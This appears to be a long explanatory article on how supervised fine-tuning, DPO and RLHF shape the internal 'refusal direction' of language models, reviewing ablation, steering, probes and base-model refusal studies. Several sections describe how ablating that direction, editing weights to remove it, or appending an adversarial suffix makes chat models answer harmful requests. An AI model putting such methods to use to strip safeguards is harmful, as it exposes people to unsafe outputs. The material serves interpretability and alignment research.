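# How supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF shape the internal signature of refusal and alignment in language models

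## What are the tuning stages, and what is an internal signature of refusal?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make such a model into an assistant, developers first train it on a vast body of text, then tune it on a much smaller set of examples, comparisons or rewards chosen to produce the behaviour they want. Part of this behaviour is refusing some requests, so the tuned model turns down a request for bomb-making instructions but still answers one for a bread recipe.

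Refusal also leaves a trace in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. These differ in a consistent way between harmful and harmless requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in the activations of each chat model they studied that turns refusal off when removed and on when added. Some tuning methods train a model to copy good answers, while others reward it for answers it generates itself, and these may not produce the same internal signature. To compare them, we first need to know what each method optimises and what such a direction measures.

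### The base model and supervised fine-tuning

The first step, pretraining, yields the base model. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product over its tokens:

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability on real text. Nothing in the objective concerns requests or harm. Given a dangerous question, a base model produces a likely continuation, which may be an answer, another question or the rest of a forum thread.

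All tuning after this point goes by the name post-training, and it usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ that the model should imitate, and the loss is the cross-entropy on the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

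$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for a token given the prompt and the response so far. (The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a system that chooses actions is called a "policy".) The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the example response. *Llama 2* (2023) computes the loss on the answer tokens only, so that the model learns to write answers and not prompts. Meta stopped collecting examples at 27,540. At this stage the model learns to refuse the same way it learns to write any other answer, by imitating examples. In one example printed in the paper, the prompt asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast of the user, and the human-written answer declines and suggests constructive feedback instead.

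### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

SFT shows a model good responses and never contrasts them with bad ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds the contrast. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe three phases, of which SFT is the first. In the second, people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a score, on these choices:

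$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. This loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

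In the third phase the language model writes responses of its own and learns from their scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference copy that is normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the current model $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training can push the model toward odd responses that are absent from the reward model's training data and that the reward model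 scores too highly.

A response consists of discrete tokens, so ordinary gradient descent cannot pass through the sampling step. Developers therefore mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them, makes the better ones more likely, and caps the size of each update. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential case, InstructGPT, which used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time.

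### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective and removes both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the objective above has an exact best solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the best model:

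$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response $y$. Putting the result into the reward-model loss then gives a loss on the language model itself, averaged over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$:

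$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\, \log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

When DPO training starts, the model equals its reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on a pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss is also 0.626 if the preferred response drops to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth. Because the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, a model can reduce it even as its preferred responses become less likely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added an extra loss term, with weight 0.2, partly to prevent this.

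On paper DPO and RLHF share an optimum, under conditions that a real training run need not meet.

A related method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines imitation and preference learning in a single loss. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces RLHF's learned reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

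### What separates the methods

The stages differ in what they teach and where the responses come from. SFT trains the model to imitate example responses, while DPO and RLHF use comparisons, which also carry information about what to avoid. SFT and the original DPO use a fixed dataset, whereas RLHF and RLVR train on responses the model has just written. *3D-Properties* (2024) calls the original DPO "off-policy" because its pairs do not come from the model being trained; later variants either sample fresh pairs for every batch or renew the dataset between rounds. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) instead groups methods by whether they use an explicit reward, as PPO does and DPO does not.

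The two differences do not always occur together. In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the developers run ordinary SFT on those responses. The data come from the model and are selected using a learned reward, but the loss is still imitation. *Llama 2* classifies this procedure as a form of RLHF, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* classifies it as part of SFT. Sorting models into "SFT" and "RLHF" by their labels will therefore put the same procedure in both categories.

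### Which models went through which stages

Developers' own reports are a better guide to how a model was tuned than the names of the tuning stages. InstructGPT is the textbook example of SFT followed by PPO, but it is poorly suited to studying refusal because Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful.

Llama 2-Chat is more useful, since its developers trained a separate reward model for safety and used its score as the reward on prompts they had flagged as risky. They trained five successive RLHF versions, using only rejection sampling up to the fourth version and then adding PPO on top. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for rejection sampling, and the smaller models were trained on the highest-scoring ones. So the 7-billion-parameter version, a convenient size for studying activations, acquired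 much of its "RLHF" by imitating a larger model before any PPO of its own.

Meta tuned Llama 3.1 Instruct in six rounds. In each round, the developers typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, ran SFT on the kept responses and other data, and then ran DPO. They had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following instructions. Human preferences also influenced the SFT data, because the reward model used to select responses was trained on them.

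In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term they introduced, to the Llama 3.1 base models. They published the model after every stage. The first, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, was tuned only with SFT and shares its base with Meta's Instruct model. Of roughly 939,000 SFT prompts, about 111,000 concern safety or other requests the model should not simply comply with. The DPO pool has about 64,000 such prompts, while the RLVR stage rewards only maths and precise instruction-following. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. Whatever the later stages do to the activations, the safe behaviour was present before them, and at this size they slightly weakened it.

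In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same three stages to train Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Instruct's SFT started from the finished Think SFT model, which raised Instruct's average score by 3.3 points in a trial run. Most of the DPO data differ from Llama's because a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the preferred responses and a tiny one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected ones, so neither came from Olmo. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reinforcement learning stage omits the KL penalty that pulls InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat towards a reference model.

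In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name, starting from Mistral 7B. They used SFT on about 200,000 dialogues, then DPO on responses that GPT-4 had rated, and did not take safety into account. If Zephyr rarely refuses, the training data are enough to explain it, so we learn nothing about DPO from that.

| Model | Stages in order | Responses used in the last stage |
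|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT, RLHF | its own samples, scored by a reward model |
| Llama 2-Chat | SFT, RLHF (rejection sampling, then PPO) | its own samples, scored by two reward models |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | SFT on data that include rejection samples, DPO; six rounds | pairs from recent Llama 3 versions, ranked by people |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | its own samples, checked automatically |
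| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR | its own samples |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RLVR only | its own samples |
| Zephyr | SFT, DPO | pairs from other models, ranked by GPT-4 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | SFT only | a fixed set of example responses |

The table has no "RLHF only" row because RLHF normally starts from an SFT model, since reinforcement learning needs a model that already produces something worth scoring. DPO also needs SFT first. When Tunstall and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, the model could not learn from the feedback at all. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT, but it uses RLVR, and none of its four training domains (maths, code, instruction-following and a general mix) is about safety. Comparing "an SFT model" with "an RLHF model" therefore nearly always means comparing SFT alone with SFT plus a further stage.

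Published labels don't always make clear how a model was tuned. Arditi and colleagues sort their models into those "aligned by fine-tuning" (Qwen Chat and Yi Chat) and those "aligned by preference optimization" (Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). The second group includes both a PPO-trained family and a DPO-trained one. Tunstall and colleagues list Mistral-Instruct as an SFT model in one table and leave its method blank in another.

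### How researchers find a refusal direction

The measurements take place in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer (the standard design for language models) keeps at each token position. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. In Arditi and colleagues' notation, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the list at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

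Attention (Attn) brings in information from positions up to and including $i$. The MLP, a small network, works on one position at a time. Because layers only add, what an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and of a concept such as harmfulness as a direction in that space.

To find the direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, the fixed markers that stand between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer, where the model has the whole request behind it and has not yet written a word. For every layer and every such position they took the mean over the harmful prompts, $\mu$, and over the harmless ones, $\nu$, and subtracted:

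$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat{r} = r/\|r\|$$

$\|r\|$ is the length of $r$, so $\hat r$ has the same direction and length 1. This gives one candidate for each combination of layer and position. Using 32 further prompts of each kind, they kept the candidate that best met three conditions: removing it stops refusals, adding it causes them, and the model's other behaviour changes little. The last condition rules out candidates whose removal stops refusals only because the model then outputs gibberish.

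Removing the direction is called ablation. One subtracts from each activation $h$ its projection on $\hat r$, which is the part of $h$ that lies along that direction:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} h)$$

Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and position. Permanently editing the weights so that no component writes along $\hat r$ has the same effect. Adding the direction, $h' = h + r$, is called steering. They steered at every position, but only at the layer from which $r$ came.

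In an invented example, a model's residual stream has two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. Two harmful requests give the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 6). Two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives $r$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request has activation $h$ = (5, 5). Its dot product with $\hat r$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so its projection is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Ablation subtracts this projection and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat r$. Steering adds $r$ to the harmless activation (3, 1) and gives (6, 5), the same activation as one of the harmful requests.

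Researchers compare the directions of two models using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.016, so a value of 0.3 between two models is far above chance, though the directions are still far from identical. The comparison makes sense only between models that share an ancestor, such as a base model and its tuned versions, because separately pretrained models have no common set of axes.

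### When a signature only correlates with refusal

An internal signature is a reproducible pattern of this sort that distinguishes a tuned model from its base model and is related to refusal. The pattern may merely accompany refusal, or refusal may depend on it.

Probes test for the weaker relation. A probe is a simple classifier meant to distinguish, say, harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations. The difference-in-means direction can itself serve as a probe, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to separate true statements from false ones. In the invented model, the four requests fall at 8.0, 7.6, 3.0 and 2.6 along $\hat r$, and a cut-off at 5.3 sorts them perfectly. This shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

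Finding out whether a model uses a direction requires intervening on it. Ablation tests whether refusal needs the direction, and steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce refusal. Activation patching is a coarser intervention because it copies a whole activation at a time. Du and colleagues describe it in three runs. They record the model's activations on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and then on a false one about Seattle. In the third run, they repeat the false statement but replace one activation, at a single layer and position, with its counterpart from the true run, and measure how far the odds move from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the answer comes from. The method also works for refusal, using a harmful and a harmless request, and one can also copy activations between a base model and its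 tuned version in either direction.

All these tests require counting refusals. Arditi and colleagues searched the output for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Since an answer can lack those phrases and still be harmless, they also used Llama Guard 2, a second model, to check whether the output was safe.

A rule for the invented model shows the difference between the two kinds of signature. Suppose its later layers produce a refusal whenever the second number exceeds 4 and ignore the first number, which perhaps tracks violent vocabulary. A probe on the first number alone still separates harmful requests (4 and 6) from harmless ones (1 and 3), but setting that number to zero changes no answer, so it is only a correlate of refusal. The direction $r$ passes the causal tests. Ablating it lowers the new request's second number from 5 to −0.6, so the model answers, and steering with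 it raises the harmless request's second number from 1 to 5, so the model refuses. However, the rule depends only on the axis (0, 1), whose cosine with $r$ is 0.8. A direction can therefore control refusal even when a sizable part of it is unrelated to refusal.

This complicates any comparison between tuning methods. Suppose a second invented model has the same rule, but its first number doesn't vary with harm. Its refusal direction is (0, 4), and the cosine between the two models is 0.8 even though refusal works the same way in both. A lower cosine after RLHF than after SFT could therefore reflect a change in how the model refuses, or a change in something else that differs between the two sets of prompts. A better test is to swap the directions between the models and check whether they still control refusal.

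The opposite mistake is also possible, because $r$ is computed by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, regardless of how the model responds. If we delete the rule from the first invented model, it never refuses anything, but $r$ is still (3, 4). The probe still sorts every request, while ablation changes nothing about refusal because the model never refuses.

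## Is the signal already present before any tuning?

A model can have a refusal direction without ever refusing, so we need to test a base model separately for a representation of harm and for a mechanism that turns this representation into a refusal. A model represents harm if its activations differ because one request is harmful and another isn't. Probes can reveal only the representation, so evidence of the mechanism has to come from refusal counts and interventions.

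### Early layers separate harmful from harmless prompts

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt and trained two simple classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmful prompts came from three public benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Accuracy was near chance on the raw token embeddings, approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models scored about as high as chat models, so they concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining.

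Zhou and colleagues argue that tuning adds the link from these concepts to the answer. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. In chat models, layers 16 to 24 typically gave words such as "sorry" or "cannot" for harmful prompts and "sure" or "glad" for harmless ones. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave formatting words such as "answer" for both. They also measured how consistently a chat model's middle layers gave the same words across harmful prompts. Across seven chat models, this consistency correlated negatively (−0.81) with the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusal.

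The 95% accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues trained the same classifiers to tell GPT-4's harmless prompts from Claude's, and average accuracy was again about 95%, even though the prompts covered very similar topics. The harmful and harmless prompts in the main experiment also came from different sources, so the classifiers could have scored just as well by recognising the source. The near-chance result on the embeddings doesn't rule this out, because at that stage the last position contains only the last token, which is the same for every prompt in a chat template.

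### Why a high probe score proves little

Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, which allows a stricter test. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, from random initialisation to the finished Instruct version. Their harmful prompts covered seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they used 1,000 prompts to compute a direction and about 150 to test it, with matching numbers of harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They computed the difference in means at layer 15 for every checkpoint, because that layer best separated harmful from harmless prompts in the Instruct model.

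Each direction's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along it than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC was already about 0.9 at the first checkpoint, where the model's weights are still random, so this score can't reflect any understanding of harm.

Maruyama and Pace suspect that the direction picks up individual words. A network with random weights still gives every word its own vector, and traces of these vectors survive into later layers. As a simplification, suppose that the activation for a prompt $x$ is just the sum of its word vectors. Then:

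$$h(x) = \sum_w n_w(x)\, v_w, \qquad r^{\top}h(x) \approx \sum_w \big(\bar n_w^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar n_w^{\,\text{harmless}}\big)\,\|v_w\|^2\, n_w(x)$$

Here $v_w$ is the vector for word $w$, $n_w(x)$ is the number of times the word occurs in $x$, and each $\bar n_w$ is its average count in one set of training prompts. The approximation works because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. The score is therefore approximately a weighted word count. If "steal" occurs mostly in the harmful training prompts, it raises the score of any new prompt that contains it, regardless of what the word means.

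To test this explanation, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary while keeping their meaning. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. It stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy, even at initialisation, so the rewriting must have left other cues in place. A direction separating true from false statements about cities did not have a near-maximum AUROC at initialisation. Both tests used the same model, which was untrained at that point, so the difference must come from the datasets.

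Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) had already found the same weakness in finished chat models. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with at least 98% accuracy, but a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%. The probes also transferred badly to new datasets. A probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with harmful prompts from BeaverTails, which Maruyama and Pace later used, recognised only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

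Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on the same Llama model correctly classified 20.6% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently learned the phrasing of benchmark prompts as well as their vocabulary. The model may still represent harm well, since a probe can rely on phrasing if that is the easiest way to separate its training prompts.

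The cleaned prompts are a fairer test because they have the same structure as the harmful originals. When Maruyama and Pace tested their directions on these prompts, AUROC was near chance for the random model and rose more or less steadily over training. The suspiciously high early scores returned with the rephrased prompts, which also differ from the originals in structure.

A high score late in training can also be due to chance. Maruyama and Pace repeated their procedure 20 times with randomly assigned labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but scores varied more between runs at later checkpoints, where some directions found with random labels separated the prompts well.

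### Better evidence for a representation of harm

Signs of a real representation remain when researchers match their prompts closely enough. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied early pretraining checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In one set of sentence pairs, the two sentences differed by one word, which was neutral in one and morally loaded in the other, such as "greeted" and "betrayed". In another set, every word was mild and the moral meaning came from the combination, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. In the untrained model, probes scored below 60% on both sets, well below the inflated scores that unmatched prompts produce. Probes could separate the pairs with loaded words by about step 1,000 and the pairs with only mild words by about step 5,000.

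A probe trained on the mild combinations also transferred to sentence types that were absent from its training data and shared almost none of the key words. Word counting can't easily explain this transfer. But these sentences describe good and bad acts, and a model might represent those differently from a request for help with a crime.

For harmful requests, the best evidence comes from steering. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six checkpoints and added each to the activations of the finished Instruct model. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of the test prompts, which were half harmful and half harmless. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly produced gibberish, and rescaling them didn't give reliable control over refusal. Starting around step 100,000 of pretraining, adding a small amount of the direction changed the refusal rate predictably but modestly. With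 directions from the post-training checkpoints, even a small amount raised the rate sharply.

So the tuned model responds to a direction that formed at least partly before tuning. This does not show that the base model refuses, because the mechanism that turns the direction into refusals is part of the Instruct model. Steering towards harmlessness reduced refusals only a little. Maruyama and Pace take this to mean that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal.

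The direction also changed during tuning, with the largest single shift between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. Most of that shift persisted through DPO to the final model. The directions for the seven categories never merged into one. Those for violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general harm direction, while the one for privacy stayed far from it.

Other comparisons also suggest a partial overlap between base and tuned models. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already push a base model's activations along its chat version's refusal direction, although shared vocabulary could contribute to this. The overlap can be small. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the base and tuned models' own directions in Olmo 3 7B.

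### Some base models refuse

Arditi and colleagues described refusal as a behaviour that develops only in fine-tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Base LLMs refuse too* by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Like Arditi and colleagues, they counted stock refusal phrases. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing every request.

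Kissane and colleagues then used 32 pairs of prompts to compute one refusal direction in each base model and another in its chat version, and applied both to the base model. In Qwen and Gemma, adding either direction raised refusals of harmful requests above 88% and also made the base models refuse harmless requests. Ablating the direction nearly eliminated their refusals. These two base models seem to have the refusal mechanism as well as the representation, and chat tuning apparently strengthened what was already there.

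LLaMA 1 gave a different result. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, and adding a direction from its chat version, Vicuna 7B, produced more refusals. Ablation, however, did not stop the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, ablating the chat direction stopped refusals, but ablating the base direction did not. This suggests that tuning gave Vicuna a mechanism that its base model lacked. The base model's refusals were also short and blunt, whereas Vicuna's were long and moralising. Steering with the base direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out.

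A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Kissane and colleagues used templates that label the next turn as an assistant's, so the base model predicts what an assistant would say. In a follow-up test reported in the comments on their post, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare user-and-assistant template. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though many of the refusals were of the incompetent kind. The 48% rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and Kissane and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact figure.

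Other base models hardly refuse at all. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful prompts and used a second model to judge the answers. The base checkpoint rarely refused, while all four tuned checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. Ablating the base checkpoint's refusal direction made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence because there were few refusals to remove. The low refusal rate does show that pretraining doesn't reliably produce refusal. Du and colleagues also found that refusal directions from base models had only limited effect in the tuned versions.

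### Did the base models learn refusal from chatbots?

Recent pretraining data may contain refusals written by chatbots. Since pretraining and SFT share an objective, a model learns from "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in the same way whether the sentence appears on a web page or in a tuning dataset. If the pretraining text contains enough of these sentences, the base model has in effect already had some refusal training.

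Kissane and colleagues considered leaked ChatGPT transcripts as a possible cause, and readers of their post suggested others. The readers said that the developers of Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, pretrained it partly on instruction data and synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, which would leave fewer examples of compliance with harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues accepted that the lack of information about both datasets was a limitation.

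LLaMA 1 is the best available check on this explanation. All of its web text predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the remaining data (less than 10%), such as books and code, are unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia also refused some, and one commenter who searched its public training data for similar refusals found none. So a model doesn't need chatbot transcripts to learn some form of refusal. Another commenter guesses that models learn it from people online, who often write that they can't help because they don't know how. That would fit the incompetent refusals.

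Chatbot text in the pretraining data may still explain the more specific finding that a base model and its chat version refuse using the same direction. Kissane and colleagues found this in the two models trained after ChatGPT's release but not in LLaMA 1, which was trained before it, as we would expect if contamination were the cause. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen is by far the smallest of the three and still shares its direction with its chat version. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable, sometimes just repeating the instruction, and its developers used older pretraining methods, either of which could also explain the difference.

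Three models are too few to separate these causes. A clean test would be to pretrain the same model twice, with and without chatbot refusals in the text, and then tune both copies identically. None of these studies did this. Comparisons between tuning methods are safest when every model starts from the same base, because a method applied to a base model that already refuses starts with an advantage.

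## Do models tuned without reinforcement learning show the same refusal signal?

Models tuned only with SFT have a refusal direction, and adding it to their activations makes them refuse harmless requests. The signal therefore doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Ablating the direction stops nearly all refusals in some SFT-only models, but in one closely studied case about four-fifths of refusals remained.

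### Fine-tuned and preference-tuned chat models

Arditi and colleagues made the widest comparison, with 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They classed six as fine-tuned and seven as preference-optimised, using labels from *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024). That paper found that adversarial triggers, strings of text optimised to make a model comply, worked better on the fine-tuned models.

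In all 13 models, across both groups, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests and produced unsafe answers, while adding it made the models refuse 100 everyday requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, answering that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

This shows that every model has a working direction, but not that the direction works equally well in each. Arditi and colleagues also published the scores they used to choose each model's direction, which allow a finer comparison. For each model family, they listed the tokens that usually open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They added up the probabilities of these tokens at the start of the answer to get $P$, and took the log-odds:

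$$\text{refusal score} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A score of 0 means the model has a 50% chance of opening with a refusal. A score of −4 means a chance of about 2%, and a score of 2 means about 88%. The table gives the range of scores in each family, with each score averaged over the 32 prompts of each kind that the researchers used for selection. The last column shows how far through the model the chosen layer lies.

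| Family (number of models) | Label | Harmful prompts, direction ablated | Harmless prompts, direction added | Depth of chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat (4) | fine-tuning | −5.4 to −4.2 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 53% to 78% |
| Yi Chat (2) | fine-tuning | −11.1 to −6.7 | 1.9 to 2.0 | 62% to 63% |
| Gemma (2) | preference | −14.4 to −12.2 | 6.7 to 6.9 | 50% to 56% |
| Llama 2 Chat (3) | preference | −5.3 to −4.4 | 2.8 to 5.9 | 26% to 65% |
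| Llama 3 Instruct (2) | preference | −9.7 to −7.8 | 0.1 to 7.7 | 31% to 38% |

Ablation doesn't separate the fine-tuned models from the preference-tuned ones. It worked least well on Qwen 72B, but even there the probability of a refusal opening was only about 1.4%, and the Llama 2 scores are close to Qwen's. Under steering, all six fine-tuned models score between 1.1 and 2.0, while six of the seven preference-tuned models score 2.8 or more. The seventh, Llama 3 70B, has the lowest steering score of all.

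These scores are weak evidence that preference training makes models easier to push towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues chose the direction with the strongest ablation effect and required only that its steering score be above zero, so a better steering direction may exist in any of these models. They also added each direction at its original length, which varies between models. Models within a family share much of their training, so the table has closer to five independent cases than thirteen. The preference label also doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because Meta used both PPO and DPO to tune these Llama 3 models, which predate Llama 3.1.

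Another experiment by Arditi and colleagues shows that a difference caused mostly by system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) can look like an effect of RLHF. They permanently removed the direction from the weights of three Qwen and three Llama 2 models, then counted how many of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark each model answered. With the default system prompts, the Qwen models answered 78% to 84% and the Llama 2 models only 4% to 23%. Without the system prompts, the Qwen models answered 75% to 79% and the Llama 2 models 61% to 80%. Llama 2's default prompt includes an explicit instruction to avoid harmful content, and Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edited models were following it.

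The edit did little damage to other abilities in either group. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score outside the 99% confidence interval of the original model's score. Both have the fine-tuning label, but two models are too few to suggest that refusal is more entangled with other abilities after SFT.

The most detailed evidence of how a model uses its refusal direction also comes from a model labelled as fine-tuned, Qwen 1.8B. Arditi and colleagues found an adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply when appended to a harmful request. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with a random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix they looked much like those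 for harmless requests.

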